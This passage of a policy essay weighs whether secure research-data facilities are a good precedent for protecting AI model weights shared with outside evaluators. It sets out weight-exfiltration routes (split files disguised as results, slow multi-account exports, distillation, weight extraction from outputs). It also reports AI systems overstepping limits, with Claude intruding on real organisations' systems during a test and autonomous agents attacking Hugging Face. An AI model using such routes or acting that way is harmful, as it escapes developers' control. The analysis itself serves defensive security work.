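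UK Biobank could also learn from its decision to stop most direct downloads in August 2024. It can often trace an exposed file to a project by the participant numbers in it, so it could publish separate exposure rates for projects that had downloads and projects that only ever used the platform, counting only files posted since the daily scans began. Comparing the number of exposures before and after August 2024 would be misleading, because a file posted in 2026 may come from a copy downloaded in 2019, and because UK Biobank now searches code sites much more thoroughly than it used to.

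Serious incidents may be too rare for such a comparison. At 1.5 incidents per 10,000 researcher-years, a facility would have about three incidents in the 20,000 researcher-years before a change. If the change halved the rate, there would be one or two in the next 20,000, and nobody could tell that improvement from luck. Counting attempted exports of microdata would give much larger numbers, but the comparison would be fair only if the facility checked equally thoroughly before and after the change.

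## Whether similar safeguards would hold for model weights

AI developers have already sent weights to outsiders under contract, and copies leaked in at least two cases. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to academics and other researchers who applied, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later, somebody posted a download link for the files on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete copies that people had already saved.

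In the second leak, in January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. People who tried it noticed that it answered much like a model sold by the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an older Mistral model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps show where a file came from. UK Biobank's project-specific participant numbers serve a similar purpose, and both methods help only after a file has leaked.

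In both cases outsiders held their own copies of the weights, so neither leak shows how well a secure research facility would protect them. The leaks are strong evidence against letting outsiders download weights under contract, including the proposal in *Beyond the Binary* to let vetted researchers download the riskiest models. Neither developer seems to have suffered much. Mistral left the leaked file online, and Meta released LLaMA's successor openly in July 2023. A leak of a developer's most capable model could be far more serious.

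### Incidents in 2026

Confirmed leaks of closed weights in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a security incident in a risk report in August 2026, but nobody took weights or reached customer data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, which is fast, but that figure doesn't show how long the problem had existed before the company noticed.

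METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page that a bug had silently disabled. According to METR (2026), an attacker found the server, asked an agent for its API key (the code that lets software use a developer's models), and used the key for three weeks, running up usage worth about $600,000. METR's staff were used to very heavy model use, and the developer was supplying it free, so no bill arrived to alert them. Similarly, one more large export from UK Biobank's platform may not have looked unusual.

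In May METR accidentally exposed a way to read unpublished results in a database. The database contained data from restricted models, which it should not have. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. Attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, had probed the same access point, but METR found no sign that they got in.

METR does not report losing any weights. It ended the March theft by cancelling the key, but cancelling a key would not stop someone from using weights they had already copied. The theft began on a machine outside METR's control, just as the UK Biobank exposures began on researchers' own laptops.

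The small number of known weight thefts is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare. The public learned of the LLaMA and Mistral leaks because the leakers published the files. A company or government that stole weights for its own use would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

### The five failures applied to weights

How far the research record carries over depends mainly on whether outsiders work on the developer's machines or receive a copy.

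| Failure in the research record | Outsiders work on the developer's machines | Outsiders receive a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared accounts | Likely to recur as more people get access | Likely, and the borrower may get the whole file |
| Files passed off as results | Hard for large models, easier for small ones | No check to evade |
| Undeleted copies | Should be rare | Very likely |
| Accidental publication | Possible through a wrong access setting | Likely |
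| Inference from permitted results | Possible for parts of a model or its behaviour | Unnecessary |

**Shared accounts.** If the hospitals are right, unvetted people exported UK Biobank data through colleagues' logins, and nothing suggests that AI researchers would guard theirs more carefully. METR says it accepts only a login standard that relies on a physical key or device, and that it limits most services to approved computers (METR (2026)). These measures stop people from sharing access by reading a login code over the phone, but a colleague at the next desk can still borrow the laptop. The account's permissions matter more, because a borrower can copy the weight files if the account allows it, but gets only answers if the account is limited to querying the model.

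**Files passed off as results.** UK Biobank blocked the export of the files it supplied, but researchers could put the same information in a new file and export that. Someone could similarly split model weights into pieces and label them as experimental results. This would be hard to detect because researchers who study how a model works internally legitimately produce large files of numbers. A checker can see that a table has one row per participant, but can't tell by looking whether a block of numbers is part of a model.

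A developer may also wrongly believe that an environment is sealed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its models and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation without internet access. The internet was in fact available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic found that Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape. But the case shows that two competent organisations can both be wrong about whether an environment is sealed, and a facility for weights would depend on getting that right.

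About 700 institutions had not confirmed deleting their UK Biobank data by June 2026. There is no reason to expect recipients of model weights to be more careful, so a developer that sends out copies should assume that some will not be deleted. Letting people use the weights on the developer's machines instead largely avoids this problem.

**Accidental publication.** Data from UK Biobank has usually leaked when researchers uploaded a data file to GitHub along with their code. Most model weights couldn't leak this way, because GitHub rejects files over 100 megabytes. But sites built for sharing models accept much larger files, and a user there could make a private model public with one wrong setting. A similar mistake has exposed a large amount of data before. In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft researchers, while publishing AI training data, had shared a link that also opened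 38 terabytes of private files.

Permitted results can sometimes reveal protected information. A reader may be able to work out a pupil's exam result from two approved tables, and researchers have similarly recovered part of a language model's weights from its outputs. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final matrix of weights from two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the public interface. A language model multiplies a list of *h* internal numbers by this fixed matrix to produce a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. There may be 50,000 scores but only about 2,000 internal numbers, so every list of scores lies in a space of *h* dimensions. Anyone who collects more than *h* complete lists can calculate *h* and recover the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

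They recovered one layer, a small part of the model. A rival can gain more in practice by training its own model on another model's answers. Stanford researchers did this in 2023 with 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Their model copied some of the original's behaviour but none of its weights. As with published tables, each answer is harmless by itself, and the loss comes from collecting many of them. But any paying customer can collect answers from a released model, so outside evaluators add to this risk mainly when they work with unreleased models.

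### File size as a safeguard

A file with basic records of all 500,000 UK Biobank participants could take up about 20 megabytes. A language model with a trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 100,000 times as much. A developer can therefore protect its weights by capping the amount of data that leaves its systems, even if nobody understands what is in the files. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that, for this reason, it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights.

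Compression weakens the cap by shrinking the weights. Quantisation, for instance, can store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, but the lower precision usually reduces quality somewhat. The table assumes a hypothetical cap of one gigabyte a day for each account.

| Parameters | Size at 16 bits | Days to export | Size at 4 bits | Days to export |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 14 | 3.5 GB | 4 |
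| 70 billion | 140 GB | 140 | 35 GB | 35 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 2,000 | 500 GB | 500 |

A thief using one account would have to go unnoticed for 500 days, but ten accounts used together would need only 50. A thief could take the smallest model within a week. Quantised copies are also good enough to be worth stealing. The leaked Mistral model was quantised, and hobbyists were running a quantised version of the smallest LLaMA model on laptops about a week after LLaMA leaked.

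An insider might not need to export the whole model. She could train a much smaller model inside the facility to imitate the large one, and take that. If a developer built its model by adjusting a public one, she may need only the adjustments, which can fit into a few hundred megabytes. A limit on network traffic also wouldn't stop her from carrying data out on a portable drive, which can easily hold 500 gigabytes.

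Large models have too many weights to steal by photographing a screen, one of the worst problems in the record of secure research data facilities. If a screen shows 5,000 characters and each character represents one 4-bit parameter, capturing a trillion-parameter model would take 200 million photographs.

A photograph can still capture a page of training code or a description of how a developer built its model. METR puts information about architecture and training in its most sensitive category, above access to unreleased models. A facility whose safeguards depend on the weights being large could protect the weights well and still leak those secrets as easily as a statistics office could leak a table.

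The cap protects the weights of large models better than it protects microdata, provided that the developer also controls drives and watches for slow exports from several accounts. It helps much less with small models.

### The chance of at least one leak

A statistics office can reasonably judge its security by how often incidents happen, because most affect few people and each does about as much harm as the last. With model weights, the first complete copy to leak does most of the damage, so a developer should judge its security by how likely it is that at least one copy leaks.

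Suppose leaks happen independently at a constant rate *r* per researcher-year. The chance of no leak in *N* researcher-years is then about e^(−*rN*), and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*rN*). The rates below are hypothetical.

| Leaks per 10,000 researcher-years | Chance over 6 researcher-years | Over 100 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.09% | 1.5% | 14% |
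| 15 | 0.9% | 14% | 78% |

The two higher rates are upper limits for a hypothetical facility with no recorded incidents in 20,000 researcher-years, assuming it notices either every incident or only one in ten. The true rates could be much lower. The limits also cover incidents of every kind, few of which would release a complete model. However, they come from a setting in which hardly anyone is known to have attempted an attack.

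An incident rate that seems excellent for microdata may be unacceptable for model weights. At 1.5 incidents per 10,000 researchers per year, a facility with 1,000 researchers would go most years without one, and a statistics office would probably be pleased with that record. A developer that gave 1,000 researchers the same kind of access would have about a one-in-seven chance of losing control of its model's weights within a year.

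To bring that chance down to 1%, the developer would need a rate of about one leak per 100,000 researcher-years. By the rule of three, showing that a facility was that safe would take 300,000 researcher-years without a leak, even if the facility noticed every incident. The ONS has about 1,900 researchers working at a time, so it would need nearly 160 years to build up that record. No research facility has that much experience, however good its safeguards are.

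The columns also show that the chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people have access. With six evaluators working for a year, the chance is below 1% even at the highest rate. A developer can therefore accept a good deal of uncertainty about its safeguards while it admits six people, but very little if it plans to admit a thousand.

The chance of any leak is lower if incidents are linked. If leaks always came in groups of three, the highest rate would produce an average of half a group over 1,000 researcher-years, and the chance of any leak would fall from 78% to 39%. The average number of leaks would be the same, but the second and third copies of the weights would add little to the damage.

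Weights also lose commercial value as better models appear, whereas a psychiatric diagnosis stays sensitive for life. A thief who gets a two-year-old model may have little to sell. But a model that could help someone make a weapon could still do so after its developer had replaced it.

### Attackers with more money and patience

Almost everyone behind the recorded incidents involving research data was careless, hurried or opportunistic. Even the people who took UK Biobank's records apparently advertised them on a public marketplace. De-identified records are worth something to criminals, but it is hard to make much money by stealing them. The weights of a leading model can be worth a great deal to a competitor or a government, which could run the model without paying to develop it.

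In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the think tank RAND sorted potential thieves into five categories by resources. The lowest is roughly one capable person with a few days and up to $1,000. The middle is about ten experts with several months and up to $1 million. The highest is about a thousand specialists with up to $1 billion and years of earlier preparation, a group only a few states could assemble. RAND described 38 distinct attack methods and set out five security levels, one meant to stop each category. Its advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and preparing for insider threats.

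On that scale, the known misuse at UK Biobank ranks near the bottom. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee named no secure research facility that outsiders had hacked, which could mean that such facilities resist skilled attackers or that skilled attackers have chosen other targets. The record doesn't show which explanation is right. It therefore provides good evidence about carelessness and borrowed logins, but little about people who steal for profit and almost none about states.

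A developer that shared weights with 50 universities would be relying on the least careful of them, because an attacker may look for the organisation with the weakest security. In May 2026, people probing METR used AI agents to search for flaws, tried to trick staff into revealing passwords and scanned new services as they appeared. METR had more security expertise than most university departments, but it still needed a tip-off to learn that it was a target. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

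AI agents may also change who counts as an insider. OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face in 2026, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Vetting, training and contracts apply to people, so a facility that lets researchers run capable agents alongside the weights would need to restrict what the agents can access. No research data centre has a long record of doing that.

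### What Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders do

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR what it calls employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic does not pay METR. Six METR staff have company computers and workspace, and can use internal tools with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That access may not include the weight files, since a company that protects its weights well would keep most of its own employees away from them too.

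OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors. Where an assessment needs it, OpenAI offers them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and "model checkpoints" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). A checkpoint is a version of the weights saved during training, but a person can work with one without holding the file. METR will "sample" checkpoints, which means running them and studying their outputs. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work inside, will analyse the checkpoints' internals, which requires software to read the weights but doesn't require anyone to take them away.

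The other two assessors have limited time as well as limited access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot with a handful of models, at least one for internal use only. Transluce's staff can see the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal tests and many records of earlier runs. The published list of what they can use doesn't include weights. OpenAI must approve each person and supplies the devices they work on.

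OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "a secure, on-site environment" among its protocols. Working under these arrangements is therefore already much more like using a research data centre than downloading the weights. As announced, none of them gives an assessor a copy to take away.

Critics mostly complain that the access is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Some outside research may eventually need the weights themselves. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that repeating another group's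 test may require them.

The announced terms give assessors rights to publish findings, which is different from a duty to publish security incidents.

- Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require cuts in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.
- OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version.
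- Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Transluce's terms don't require either side to disclose a leak or a near miss publicly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did include reporting incidents among the evaluators' tasks in a September pledge, quoted in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). But later that month Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for how such evaluators should report. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). That is normal practice for security flaws, and reasonable if the delay is short.

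The law does little to make thefts of weights public. Under California's 2025 act on frontier AI, a theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice agree to report serious security breaches, including stolen weights, to the regulator within five days, but the public may never see those reports.

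METR voluntarily disclosed its two incidents, explaining what caused them and why it had missed them. It also keeps an internal log of slips and near misses.

### Research facilities as a precedent

Supporters of outside access can make a good case from the research record. Statistics offices have let thousands of outsiders study confidential records for two decades, which is good evidence that theft isn't routine. The offices have also learned, often from their own mistakes, which safeguards matter. These include keeping the data in one place, because copies get lost, and giving people a permitted route that is nearly as quick as the shortcuts they would otherwise take. A developer starting from nothing would take years to learn this.

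Secure facilities suit weights better than microdata in some respects. A large file is easier to stop from leaving, a photograph of it is useless, and an evaluator who wants to know whether a model deceives its users only needs to run it. The number of people with access can also stay small. A supporter of outside access can fairly argue that six people on company computers add little to the risk from a developer's own staff, many more of whom presumably work near the weights every day.

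The record of secure data facilities is weak evidence that similar safeguards would protect model weights. The periods without a known disclosure are too short to show that breaches are as rare as they would need to be for weights, and nobody knows what share of incidents the facilities noticed. The facilities have also rarely faced well-funded attackers. The ONS record is evidence about honest researchers, so citing it to reassure the public about weights would not address the threat from spies.

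Arrangements that lack the main safeguard of secure data facilities, output checking, also tend to benefit from those facilities' reputation. The Five Safes framework, for example, gave credibility to UK Biobank's platform, which did not check outputs. An AI developer could announce a "secure environment" with vetted people and approved projects but no such checks, and it would sound just as convincing.

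The checkers' interests also differ. The ONS checks an economist's table to protect the pupils in the data, and it usually has no stake in whether her findings are flattering. When Anthropic checks METR's report, it is checking a report about itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain that the cuts mattered, but readers can't judge the redacted evidence for themselves.

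Gyges goes further and argues that METR can't be a meaningful check at all, because its staff have social ties to AI companies and Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes. METR acknowledges the ties. The second objection seems stronger, since a company could withdraw access even from an evaluator with no such ties.

Research facilities have some outside oversight, at least in Britain, where the UK Statistics Authority can withdraw a facility's accreditation. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, wrote the rules for their own outside assessors. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A body outside the companies could settle disputes over redactions and require the companies to test their export controls with planted files and publish the results.
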